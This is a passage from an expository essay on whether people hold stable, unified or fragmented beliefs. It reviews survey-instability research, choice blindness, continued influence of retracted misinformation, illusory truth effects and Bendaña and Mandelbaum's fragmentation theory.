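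Other political scientists, including Christopher Achen in 1975, blamed measurement error. On their view, most people have stable opinions, but survey questions are vague, and opinions are hard to translate into points on a scale. Zaller and Feldman object that "measurement error" is so far little more than a name for unexplained variation.

A simplified calculation shows why the dispute has been so hard to settle. Suppose a question has two sides, with equal numbers of people on each, and thirteen people in twenty (65 per cent) take the same side twice. Each explanation can produce that figure:

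| Explanation | Assumption | Same side in two interviews | In three | In four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people have no opinion | 30% never change sides and 70% answer at random | 65% | 47.5% | 39% |
| People sample mixed considerations | For everyone, the reasons that come to mind favour their usual side 77.4% of the time | 65% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Measurement error | Everyone has a fixed opinion, and expresses it correctly 77.4% of the time | 65% | 47.5% | 36% |

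For two interviews, the first row is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the other rows are 0.774² + 0.226² ≈ 0.65. In this simple case, a third interview doesn't separate the first row from the others, so a good fit to three interviews can't show that anyone lacks an opinion. A fourth would separate them, but only slightly. More interviews would never separate the second row from the third, because those rows differ only in whether the opinion or the report of it varies.

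### Averaging several answers

In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder argued that measurement error explains why people's answers change. They averaged each person's answers to several related questions and found that the averages were much more stable than the single answers. They concluded that most people do have stable opinions, at least on broad areas of policy. Freeder and colleagues found the same effect in answers people gave in 1972 and again in 1976 to survey questions about taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. The correlation between the two years was 0.43 for single questions and 0.61 for the average of all four.

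But averaging reduces random variation whether it came from vague wording or from which considerations happened to come to mind. If each answer consists of a steady leaning plus an independent random part, averaging four answers cuts the variance of the random part to a quarter. The steady part might be four stored opinions or a person's overall balance of considerations about government.

Freeder and colleagues therefore compared groups whose answers measurement error should affect equally, since a vague question should be vague for everyone. They sorted people by whether they knew which presidential candidate was further left on each of the four issues. Among people who got all four right in both years, the correlation between their average answers in 1972 and 1976 was 0.88. Among those who got none right, it was only 0.36, even after averaging. General knowledge of politics made much less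 difference, which may be why earlier researchers who relied on it got mixed results.

They found a similar pattern within individuals, who were more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew where the parties or candidates stood on it. Differences in how seriously people take surveys cannot easily explain this. They estimate that only 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), however, argue in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* that researchers have overstated both the instability and the incoherence of public opinion.

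This is good evidence that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves, but it doesn't show that the stable ones are stored. Freeder and colleagues allow that informed voters may make up an answer during the interview by thinking of what their party wants. A Democrat who had stored only "I'm a Democrat" and "Democrats are for government health insurance" could support it in both 1972 and 1976. Cynthia's belief that she has fewer than 101 beers is similarly stable because she can derive it whenever anyone asks.

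### Reasons before and after an answer

Changing the order of questions can change the answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 per cent of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the figure rose to 73 per cent. A person who simply looked up a stored opinion would give the same answer either way. One possible explanation is that people construct their answers, and the earlier question made them think about fairness. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored in separate fragments could say instead that the earlier question activated a different fragment.

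Zaller and Feldman tried to observe more directly how people construct opinions. In 1987 interviewers asked several hundred people about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to black Americans, and questioned most of them again a month later. Half answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds, while the other half said what came to mind before they answered. Across the two interviews, about three quarters of the second group showed some sign of conflict on each issue, such as giving reasons on both sides.

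If people retrieve opinions they formed long ago, the thoughts they have during an interview needn't match their answers. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park had found cases where the two didn't match. In this study, people's reasons did match their answers, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.83 in the group that gave reasons after answering and 0.31 to 0.57 in the group that gave them first.

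Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this gap to errors in recording the second group's answers. Another possible explanation is that people think up reasons to suit an answer they have just given. If so, the higher correlations are weak evidence of where the answers came from. The lower correlations are better evidence, but a stored opinion could also produce them by bringing matching reasons to mind. Zaller and Feldman accept that the correlations alone don't prove that the reasons caused the answers. Zaller later conceded that the broader model he built on these ideas works for attitudes that follow political leaders but leaves out less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape.

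### Defending a choice you didn't make

People can think up reasons to suit an answer. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the person pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid that photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked them to pick it up and explain their choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

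The participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at the time, and at most 26 per cent counting those they claimed afterwards to have noticed. They did little better when the two faces looked very different. Most explained a choice they hadn't made, with as much confidence and detail as when they explained a real one. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, which can't have been why they chose the other. But some trace of the real choice had survived in a few participants, who gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

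Johansson and colleagues call this "choice blindness". It doesn't show much about belief, because few people have any reason to store a preference between two strangers. Moral and political opinions are a better test. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

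The first page of the questionnaire had a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, leaving their original ratings next to statements that meant the opposite. After they turned back to the page, the experimenter asked them to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which now expressed the opposite view.

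Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked. They did have views on these statements, since Hall and colleagues left out neutral ratings and the average missed reversal moved a participant's opinion by 4.4 points. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their rating was more extreme, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals where they had chosen 1 or 9.

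Someone with a single settled opinion about surveillance should object when their questionnaire appears to show that they endorsed the opposite view. People objected about half the time. The cases where they didn't object don't quite refute the idea of a single store, because a person's own mark on a questionnaire is decent evidence of what they thought a few minutes ago, and they might trust it over their memory. That would explain why someone accepts the reversed rating, but it explains less well why they can then argue for it so easily.

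Bendaña and Mandelbaum reply that these people have stored both opinions, and that different cues bring out each one. They add that the effects can last and influence later decisions. But the experimenters chose which statements to reverse, so on this view people must already have stored contrary opinions on whatever the experimenters picked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can explain this, since they think people initially believe every claim they understand, and anyone who follows the news will have met both sides. They admit that this theory of how people acquire beliefs is controversial. The constructive explanation requires only that people have considerations on both sides, which Zaller and Feldman found in most of the people who had to stop and think.

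*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains, and have found that people can come to like the option they had rejected. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people also made the reverse mistake, confidently rejecting an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action, and that this changed their later preferences. So people may come to store an answer that they first constructed on the spot. If Sydney says "yes, there's beer" often enough, she may end up with a belief that she didn't have when her housemate first asked.

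### Two guesses from one person

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also draw on a 2008 experiment in which Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions whose exact answers they were unlikely to know. One question was how many of all the airports in the world, in per cent, are American. After each person had guessed, the researchers surprised them by asking for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The second guess was worse on average, but the average of a person's two guesses had a smaller error than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart.

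Averaging two guesses helps most when their errors fall on opposite sides of the right answer. Suppose the answer is 30 per cent, and Sydney guesses 22 and later 42. Her errors are 8 and 12, but the average of her guesses is 32, which is off by only 2. If she had guessed 38 and then 42, the errors would again have been 8 and 12, but the average would have been 40, which is worse than her first guess.

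Over many questions, the benefit depends on how closely the two errors match. Let E be the average squared error of a single guess, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same both times. Let r be the correlation between the errors, which we can assume average out to zero. Then

> average squared error of the two guesses combined = E × (1 + r) / 2.

If E is 100 and r is 1, combining the guesses leaves the error at 100. If r is 0.8, the error falls to 90, and if r is 0.4, it falls to 70. So the larger benefit after three weeks suggests that the errors had become more independent.

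Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that if beliefs were kept in a single store, we should expect the opposite. If Sydney could use everything she knows, her first guess would already be her best, and a second guess could only add noise. They think the two guesses came from different fragments containing different information.

Their argument assumes that people's first guess contains no noise. If it does contain noise, a single store of beliefs and a slightly random way of answering are enough to produce the benefit. Suppose Sydney has one consistent body of information about airports, which leaves her unsure which number between 15 and 45 is right, and she names a number from that range. She would do better on average by combining two such numbers, because their mean tends to be closer to the middle of her range.

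The effect of the delay is no harder to explain. If Sydney guesses again immediately, she remembers her first guess and stays close to it, but three weeks later she has probably forgotten it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum include this anchoring in their own explanation. They also note that the experimenters asked people not to give the same answer twice, which could have made the second guess worse by pushing it away from a good first one.

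The result is evidence against the view that people consult all their information perfectly every time. But it has little bearing on whether beliefs are stored more than once, because the participants presumably had no stored figure for airports and had to construct both guesses. It is still unclear whether they drew on one body of information or several.

### Changes that fade

An implicit bias is a tendency to associate a group of people with some trait, and it can affect how someone responds without their intending it. Psychologists often measure these biases by timing people's reactions. They have found ways to reduce them in the laboratory, but when Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) and other researchers retested people after a short delay, the biases had come back.

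If people had one stored association and the experimenters had weakened it, it should have stayed weak until something strengthened it again. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that a person with a strong bias has many copies of the association in different fragments. The experimenters change only the active copy, and the later test measures one of the others.

A theory of construction can explain the same result without any copies. Zaller and Feldman argue that people answering surveys are more likely to draw on ideas they have thought about recently. If the same is true in reaction-time tests, an exercise that makes people think of admirable members of a group would bring those examples to mind in a test soon afterwards. After a few days, the examples would be no more likely to come to mind than anything else the person knows about the group.

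Researchers could compare these explanations by bringing people back to the same room after a long delay. If the altered copy belongs to a fragment that the room activates, the reduction in bias should reappear there but not elsewhere. If the reduction depended only on recent thoughts, it should have faded everywhere. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum count the passage of time as a change of context, so if the reduction didn't reappear, they could say that the delay had activated a different fragment. Unless they can say in advance which changes of context matter, the experiment could support their theory but not count against it.

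## Using information one has rejected: evidence for contradictory beliefs, 1993 to now

Suppose Sydney's housemate tells her that there is beer in the fridge, then admits a minute later to having confused today with last week. If Sydney keeps one orderly store of beliefs, she deletes the claim and anything she had inferred from it. If she instead forms her opinions from whatever comes to mind, the beer may still come to mind that evening, even though she remembers that the housemate retracted the claim. Psychologists have run many experiments of this kind, the most famous of which involve a warehouse fire.

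### Paint and gas in the closet

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published their best-known article on the subject in 1994, but they had already described the design in *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992). They adapted it from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Sixty-four students read thirteen short messages about a warehouse fire, one to a page, without turning back. For most of them, the fifth message said that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One group read in the next message that this was wrong and the closet had been empty. Another group read the same correction in the twelfth message. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

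The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts in the messages, and ten, such as "What could have caused the explosions?", required an inference. The last two asked whether the students had noticed any correction or contradiction.

Everyone in the late-correction group recalled the correction, as did 90.9 per cent of the early-correction group. Yet people in the late group still made an average of 3.5 inferences that fitted the story of carelessly stored paint and gas, and those in the early group made 4.0, compared with 1.3 in the control group. Excluding the few people who had forgotten the correction did not change the pattern. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, citing the 1994 article, put the average at 4.9 inferences out of ten, and report that 90 per cent of those who saw the correction still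 referred to the paint or gas. They don't give the control group's figure, which matters because some people will blame carelessness for a fire whatever they have read.

People may draw conclusions from the paint and gas before the correction arrives, and afterwards be unable to find and delete them all. If that were the explanation, an immediate correction should have worked better than a later one, but it didn't. The early group also read about the fire's particular features only after the correction, so they can hardly have used the paint to explain those features beforehand, and seem instead to have done so after reading that there was no paint.

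### Why go back to it?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that people in this experiment believed both the report and the correction, stored them in separate fragments, and used one or the other depending on the question. They describe a similar result from 1992. Anderson and Kellam had people think about how firefighting might be connected with attitudes to risk, then showed them data that contradicted the view they had reached. The participants accepted the data and relied on it when answering abstract questions, but went back to their original view when answering questions about concrete cases.

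Another possibility is that people believe only the correction but don't always retrieve it. *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes an account in which a question about toxic fumes automatically brings the paint to mind, and the person must also retrieve the correction to rule it out.

Johnson and Seifert themselves favoured a third explanation. A correction that only says the closet was empty leaves the fire unexplained, and people keep using the paint because nothing else fills the gap. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested this in two experiments. In one of them, some students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Eighty per cent of them remembered this, but they averaged only 1.13 inferences about such materials, compared with 3.40 for students who had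 read about the closet and then the correction. Merely having paint in memory was not enough. (Students who read about the closet and never saw a correction averaged 3.88, so the correction had achieved very little.)

In the other experiment, some students also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances:

| What the students read | Inferences about paint and gas | Inferences about arson | Direct references to paint and gas |
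|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

Students made far fewer inferences from the paint when another cause was available, which supports the idea of a gap. Hamby, Ecker and Brinberg, in *How Stories in Memory Perpetuate the Continued Influence of False Information*, likewise conclude that the effect depends on the stories people have in memory. But students in the third row still mentioned the materials directly almost as often as the other students did. Some of these mentions may be harmless, since the count included students' summaries of what they had read.

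A correction may also seem odd as a piece of conversation. Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *The Implications of Corrections*, point out that we expect people to say only what is true and relevant, so a reader may wonder why anyone mentioned paint. They found that corrections worked better if they explained the mistake, for instance by saying that the cans turned out to contain coffee and soda. Connor Desai (2018), in *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, tested explanatory corrections in several scenarios and found no such benefit.

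### Could the readers be consistent?

Connor Desai also included a control group who read about the paint only in the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. According to Laurent and colleagues, this group referred to the materials just as often as people who had first read the report and then its retraction. So the paint's influence doesn't seem to depend on people first accepting the report as true.

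A reader with a single consistent set of beliefs could behave in the same way, provided that those beliefs come in degrees. Suppose that, after reading the correction, she still gives a credence of 0.2 to there having been paint in the closet, because the police have already contradicted themselves once. She then reads about toxic fumes and explosions. If she thinks these had a probability of 0.8 with paint in the closet and 0.1 without it, her credence in the paint should become

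> (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67.

She remembers the correction and gave it a lot of weight, and "burning paint" is now her best guess. Evidence of arson would change this. If petrol-soaked rags make the probability of the fumes and explosions, say, 0.9 with paint and 0.7 without, her credence in the paint would be only about 0.24. This would explain why an alternative cause helps, why the timing of the correction makes no difference, and why a shop across the street doesn't have the same effect as a closet in the warehouse.

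This explanation requires the person to have some doubts about the correction. Johnson and Seifert asked whether people remembered it, which doesn't rule out such doubts. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) argue that failure to accept retractions contributes to the effect. Such failure is probably not the whole explanation, because other researchers have found substantial effects with retractions that participants rated as highly credible.

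The way psychologists have counted inferences is also a problem. Bush and colleagues counted hedged answers such as "if there was paint", and one of their sample answers to the question about fumes is "They thought oil and paint cans", which reports somebody else's opinion. Several of the questions ask only what was possible or what could have happened. When Johnson and Seifert asked the students in the shop experiment directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1 per cent named the paint and gas, although nearly two thirds had mentioned them without qualification somewhere. Mentioning the paint is therefore a poor guide to what someone thinks caused the fire. The result doesn't show that the correction worked, since about two thirds of the students had never seen one.

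The basic effect has held up, though it now looks smaller. Laurent and colleagues translated the original messages into French and gave them to 44 people online. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four explanations, one of which involved the paint and gas. People who had read the report and its retraction gave that explanation an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, leaving nearly two thirds for the other explanations. The control group gave it 15.8, and an even split would have given it 15. The difference between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in the original experiment, but with so few participants the true figure could be close to zero or larger than one.

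Connor Desai found continued influence in only some scenarios, and calls it a "tenuous claim" that rests on a small and unrepresentative set of stories. That seems too harsh, since many laboratories have found the effect, but it is better evidence that people are reluctant to give up a good explanation than that they hold contradictory beliefs.

### Do people believe whatever they understand?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum have a more general reason to expect contradictory beliefs. They accept a theory that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert took from Spinoza, on which to understand a claim is to believe it, and rejecting it is a separate step that takes time and attention. Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. On Spinoza's view, someone interrupted while considering false claims should be left believing them, whereas on Descartes's view interruptions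 should cause no such one-sided error.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) had people read reports of two robberies on a screen and then recommend prison sentences. True statements appeared in black and false ones in red. For some readers, the false statements made a crime sound worse, and for others they made it sound milder. Half the readers also had to watch for the number five in a stream of digits. The distracted readers recommended about eleven years when the false statements were damning and about six when they were mild. For readers without the extra task, the difference was only about a year.

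Later experiments have limited the theory a good deal. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) noticed that denying a claim often tells you very little. Learning that someone doesn't own a television is much more informative than learning that they don't own a particular old car. When the denial was informative, distraction did not make people misremember false claims as true. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that readers with relevant knowledge could reject false statements quickly even while busy with something else. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) looked for the one-sided error in memory and did not find it.

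In one of Gilbert's earlier experiments, people learned the supposed meanings of Hopi words. Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated it but varied how plausible the claims were. Interrupted participants tended to remember plausible claims as true and implausible ones as false. If people automatically believed whatever they understood, plausibility should have made no difference at that stage.

Some results, by contrast, go further than Gilbert's theory. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) found that statements marked as false influenced people's judgements even when participants were not distracted and should have had enough attention to reject them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 1985 study in which people used information in their inferences even though experimenters had warned them beforehand that it would be false. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*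 (2010) similarly reports that a detailed warning about the continued influence of retracted information reduced people's reliance on it but did not eliminate it.

The evidence fits a weaker theory that people tend to accept what they read unless something they know counts against it. This tendency would still leave people with many false beliefs and some contradictory ones. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that someone who reads an absurd claim and dismisses it has briefly believed it.

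### The kilt and the sari

Repetition can affect people's judgements even when they know better. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, perhaps because familiar sentences are easier to process and people take the ease as a sign of truth. It was natural to assume that this "illusory truth effect" applied only to trivia that people couldn't check against their own knowledge.

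Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh (2015) tested that assumption. People read a list of statements and rated how interesting each one was, then rated the truth of a longer list that mixed those statements with new ones. Later they took a general knowledge test. Reading that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots made people rate the claim as truer, even if they could correctly name the kilt.

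Bendaña and Mandelbaum take this as a separate source of evidence for inconsistent beliefs. They report that people who had to answer simply "true" or "false" judged about half of the known falsehoods true after a single earlier exposure. Repetition doesn't account for all of these errors, because people also accept some falsehoods that they haven't seen before and would reject on reflection. The effect of repetition is the difference between the acceptance rates for repeated and new falsehoods.

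Even a real increase needn't mean that anyone has stored the belief that Scots wear saris. Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people arrive at their ratings. In one, people search their knowledge first and rely on ease of processing only if they find nothing. In the other, they rely on ease if the sentence feels easy and otherwise search their knowledge. The second model fitted better. On that model, people have one belief about kilts but don't retrieve it when the sentence about saris feels easy.

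Brashier and colleagues (2020) found that when people judged the accuracy of each statement on first seeing it, repetition no longer made falsehoods seem truer if people had the knowledge to reject them. But Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) found that repetition raised truth ratings at every level of plausibility, even for very implausible claims. Their results suggest that a rating can rise and still be low. A person who moves from "definitely false" to "almost certainly false" is slightly less sure that the claim is false, but has not come to believe it.

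### Old fears in new rooms

Experiments on animals provide better evidence that later learning can leave earlier learning in place. If a bell regularly comes before food, a dog learns to salivate at the bell. If the bell then rings repeatedly without food, the dog stops salivating, which psychologists call extinction. But if the dog learned the association in one room and extinction took place in another, the dog will salivate at the bell again when it returns to the first room, without new training, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum recount. Researchers have found this effect, called renewal, in almost every kind of conditioning they have tried, in humans as well as animals, and after as many as 160 extinction trials. A response can also return simply because time has passed.

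Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain renewal as they explain the return of implicit biases, with copies of the association in different fragments. Mark Bouton, the psychologist who has done most of the work on renewal, instead proposes that the animal learns both that the bell means food and that it does not, which makes the bell ambiguous, like a word with two meanings. The surroundings determine which meaning the animal retrieves. Bouton adds that what the animal learns second depends more on the surroundings than what it learned first does.

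The response can also return in a third room, where the dog has never heard the bell, because the dog retrieves the "no food" lesson mainly where it learned it, while the original lesson carries over to new places. If each room activated its own copy of the association, it would be unclear what the dog should do in a room for which it has no copy. A defender of copies could say that the oldest copy is the default, but that would borrow Bouton's assumption.

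There is strong evidence that minds keep old associations alongside newer ones that conflict with them. But these associations may not be beliefs. Someone whose fear of spiders fades in a clinic and comes back at home may have known in both places that the spiders were harmless.

### When the new theory doesn't replace the old one

Something similar seems to happen with scientific theories. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 college-educated adults to judge 200 statements from ten areas of science and mathematics as true or false, as fast as they could. Science and untutored intuition agree on some of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and disagree on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". People were slower and less accurate when the two disagreed, even though they had presumably learned the right answer many years before. Shtulman and Harrington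 later found the same kind of conflict in professional scientists.

The delay shows that the old idea still interferes with people's answers, but not that they still believe it. Like the Müller-Lyer illusion, the sun's apparent movement across the sky persists when you know better. You might hesitate over "The Earth revolves around the sun" because you have to ignore an appearance, not because you have stored a rival theory. This explanation works less well for subjects like genetics, where there is nothing comparable to see.

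Legare, Evans, Rosengren and Harris (2012) reviewed evidence that people use both natural and supernatural explanations for the same events, including illness and death. Adults don't simply outgrow the supernatural ones as they learn more science. In earlier research in South Africa, Legare and Gelman found people who knew that a virus causes AIDS and also blamed witchcraft. But many of these combinations are consistent, though one of the beliefs may well be false. A virus can explain how someone fell ill, and witchcraft can explain why that person, and not a neighbour, met an infected partner.

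The clearest case of divided knowledge comes from research on Australian bushfires. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experienced fire commanders to predict how simulated fires would spread when a light wind was blowing downhill. Fires tend to spread uphill and with the wind, so the slope and the wind favored opposite directions. When the researchers described the fire as one to be brought under control, the commanders nearly always expected it to spread with the wind. But they expected an identical fire to spread uphill, against the wind, when it was described as a back burn, which firefighters light to remove the fuel in front of a larger fire.

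The same physics applies to both fires. The label may carry some information, since people light back burns only where they expect them to burn in a useful direction, but it should not have reversed the predictions of commanders who already knew the wind and the slope. They weren't novices or confused, and each prediction was sensible in the context where they usually needed it. Lewis said something similar about himself, with one belief on Nassau Street and another on the train.

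### Dead and alive

One famous finding turned out not to be evidence that people hold contradictory beliefs. Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) asked students how far they agreed with various conspiracy theories. The more they agreed that Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more they tended to agree that someone had murdered her. In another study, the more people agreed that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound, the more they agreed that he was still alive. Wood and colleagues suggested that a broader conviction that the authorities are covering something up supports both ideas. Many readers concluded that conspiracy theorists believe Diana is both dead and alive.

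A positive correlation between ratings of two contradictory theories can't show that anyone believes both. Suppose 100 people rate the theories that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her death, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Eighty give each theory a 1. Ten give murder a 6 and the faked death a 2, and the other ten do the reverse. Nobody believes both theories, yet the correlation between the ratings is about +0.29. It is positive because the eighty who reject both theories are lowest on both scales, and everyone else is at least a little higher on each. Among the remaining twenty, the correlation is −1.

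In *Just Dead, Not Alive* (2023), van Prooijen and colleagues tested more than two dozen sets of contradictory theories on several thousand people. Ratings of the contradictory theories often correlated positively, but mainly because of participants who disbelieved both. Some individuals may still believe both. A person can also consistently find each of two incompatible stories quite likely, as long as the credences add up to no more than 1. To find real contradictions, researchers have to count the people who endorse both claims, since they can't infer contradictions from an average.

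### When is using a claim enough for believing it?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's reading of the warehouse experiment depends on their explicit assumption that people believe a claim if they rely on it in an inference that isn't hypothetical. They need to exclude hypothetical inferences because anyone who knows that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street can infer that he lives in London without believing that he exists. But this exclusion makes the experiment harder to interpret, because asking what "could" have caused an explosion invites hypothetical reasoning.

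The theory Mandelbaum prefers defines belief by its whole role in the mind, and use in inference is only part of that role. In *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum also include what causes a belief, how it affects other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. They discuss smokers who had nicotine-free cigarettes but believed they contained nicotine. These smokers showed the same activity in a brain region involved in learning from rewards as people who were getting nicotine.

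By that standard, there is a good case that the fire commanders hold contradictory beliefs, at least if they fight fires as they predict them, because each expectation would then determine where they sent people and equipment. It is less clear that the reader who writes "burning paint" does. If she also warned the clean-up crew about gas cylinders, or bet money that investigators would find melted paint cans, it would be natural to say that she believed the first report despite remembering its retraction. If she did neither, and said "oh, but the closet was empty" as soon as someone pointed out her answer, the answer would look more like a guess she hadn't checked.

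Her quick change of mind wouldn't settle the question, though, because Lewis also gave up two of his beliefs about Princeton once he put them together, and it would be strange to conclude that he had never held them. The cases differ in how much each person did with the claim beforehand. Lewis had used his beliefs for some time to point and find his way, while Johnson and Seifert's readers only answered questions about a fire in a story.

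## A theory of separate belief stores, 2021 to now

If Lewis really held contradictory beliefs about Princeton for some time, something must have kept those beliefs separate. Lewis and most later philosophers of fragmentation used fragments to describe people and left the mechanism to psychologists. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose a mechanism. They claim memory consists of separate structures and suggest rules for how a mind creates, searches and joins them.

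Lewis and Stalnaker define a fragment as a non-empty set of possible worlds, so it is automatically consistent. Bendaña and Mandelbaum instead treat a fragment as a container of representations, which can logically contain both P and "not P". They make the empirical claim that when this happens, the mind revises one of the two.

### Five theses against five

They set out their theory, which they call Fragmentation, as a rival to each thesis of the web of belief:

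| Web of belief | Fragmentation |
|---|---|
| Unity (one database) | Isolation: information sits in separate fragments, and the mind can open each one independently. |
| Consistency (other beliefs adjust to fit a change) | Inconsistency: a contradiction inside a fragment sets off revision, but a contradiction between fragments need not. |
| Quineanism (the whole store affects revision) | Locality: revision normally happens in one fragment at a time. |
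| Uniqueness (no duplicates) | Redundancy: different fragments may hold copies of the same belief. |
| Conservatism (changes that need many revisions are unlikely) | Multiple Resistance: the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change. |

The two models make opposite predictions about three things. On the web model, new information should replace whatever contradicts it, whereas a fragmented mind will very probably store both. Changing rooms should not affect what people remember on the web model, unless the room is relevant to the task, but it should have a large effect if their minds are fragmented. Finally, the web model implies that beliefs about logic and arithmetic are the hardest to give up, because giving one up would mean revising infinitely many others. Bendaña and Mandelbaum instead expect the hardest to be beliefs that people identify with, such as the belief that they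 are good or clever.

They think the experiments on retracted reports, returning fears and second guesses support their theory. On the web model, all of a person's beliefs guide action at once, so someone with contradictory beliefs would have to act on both. They ask how someone could wash if they believed both that their bathtub was full of snakes and that it wasn't.

They use "contradiction" mainly to mean a pair of beliefs of the form P and "not P". They are less sure what a mind does about conflicts that take several steps of reasoning to expose. No two of Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton contradicted each other, so it isn't clear that he needed more than one fragment to hold them. He may just never have worked out what followed from them.

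### Coffee at Bar Bert

Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain most of their rules with the example of a café called Bar Bert. When you first walk in, your mind opens a new fragment and labels it with your concept of the place, BAR BERT. They call this the Environmental Principle. Over coffee you learn the word "pusillanimous" and come to believe that cowards are pusillanimous and that the word is a needlessly pretentious synonym for "cowardly". Both beliefs go into the BAR BERT fragment, although neither is about cafés.

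You then visit another new café, Cafe Cat, where a friend tells you some news about Bar Bert. The news goes into a new fragment, CAFE CAT. Later, somebody mentions Bar Bert. According to the Headings Principle, your mind searches the labels on fragments before their contents, so you open BAR BERT and miss your friend's news. This would happen even if CAFE CAT contained more information about Bar Bert than BAR BERT did.

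A fragment therefore differs from a mental file, which philosophers usually describe as a collection of information about one thing. A file on Bar Bert would include the friend's news and leave out the cowards. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* argues that the two do different jobs and that a good model of belief needs both.

Suppose you become a regular at Bar Bert and learn there that warblers pass through New York in May. Because the bar is familiar, your mind stores this fact in the existing fragment. If you care about birds, it may also copy the fact into a fragment headed WARBLER, because any concept can become a heading if it matters enough to you. If you are busy or distracted, it doesn't make the copy.

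One day you are looking at birds in a park and wonder when the warblers come through. Your mind searches in roughly this order:

1. The fragment that is already active, which is normally the one for the park.
2. A fragment headed WARBLER.
3. A fragment headed by something else you have noticed or are thinking about, such as TREE or NEW YORK (the Secondary Property Principle).
4. A fragment you have used very recently (the Recency Principle).
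5. Your largest fragment, measured by the number of links between the beliefs in it (the Size Principle).

If you never copied the fact about May, it is only in BAR BERT. You will find it if you have just come from the café, or if BAR BERT is your largest fragment. Otherwise you won't find it until somebody says "Bar Bert". This prediction sounds wrong for anything people use often, so the theory depends heavily on copying.

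Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 2008 experiment by Hupbach and colleagues as evidence that new surroundings create new fragments. Participants memorised twenty everyday objects that came in a distinctive container, such as a blue basket. Later they learned a second set, which lay on a table. Just before this, some participants were taken back to the first room and asked what they remembered of the earlier session. The others learned the second set in a different room with a different experimenter. When the reminded group later tried to list the first set, they included many objects from the second, but they didn't include objects from the first set when listing the second. The other group made fewer mistakes, about equally in both directions.

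Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the reminder opened the fragment for the first set, so the second set went into it too. This explains why objects from the second set turned up in lists of the first. But if both sets were in one fragment, objects from the first should also have turned up in lists of the second. To explain why they didn't, the theory needs another assumption, perhaps that the second set also had its own fragment.

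### When two fragments are open at once

Contradictory fragments cause no trouble as long as only one of them is active. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the mind usually keeps only one active to save effort. On their view, it opens a fragment only when something triggers a search for that fragment's heading, and it stops searching once it finds the heading.

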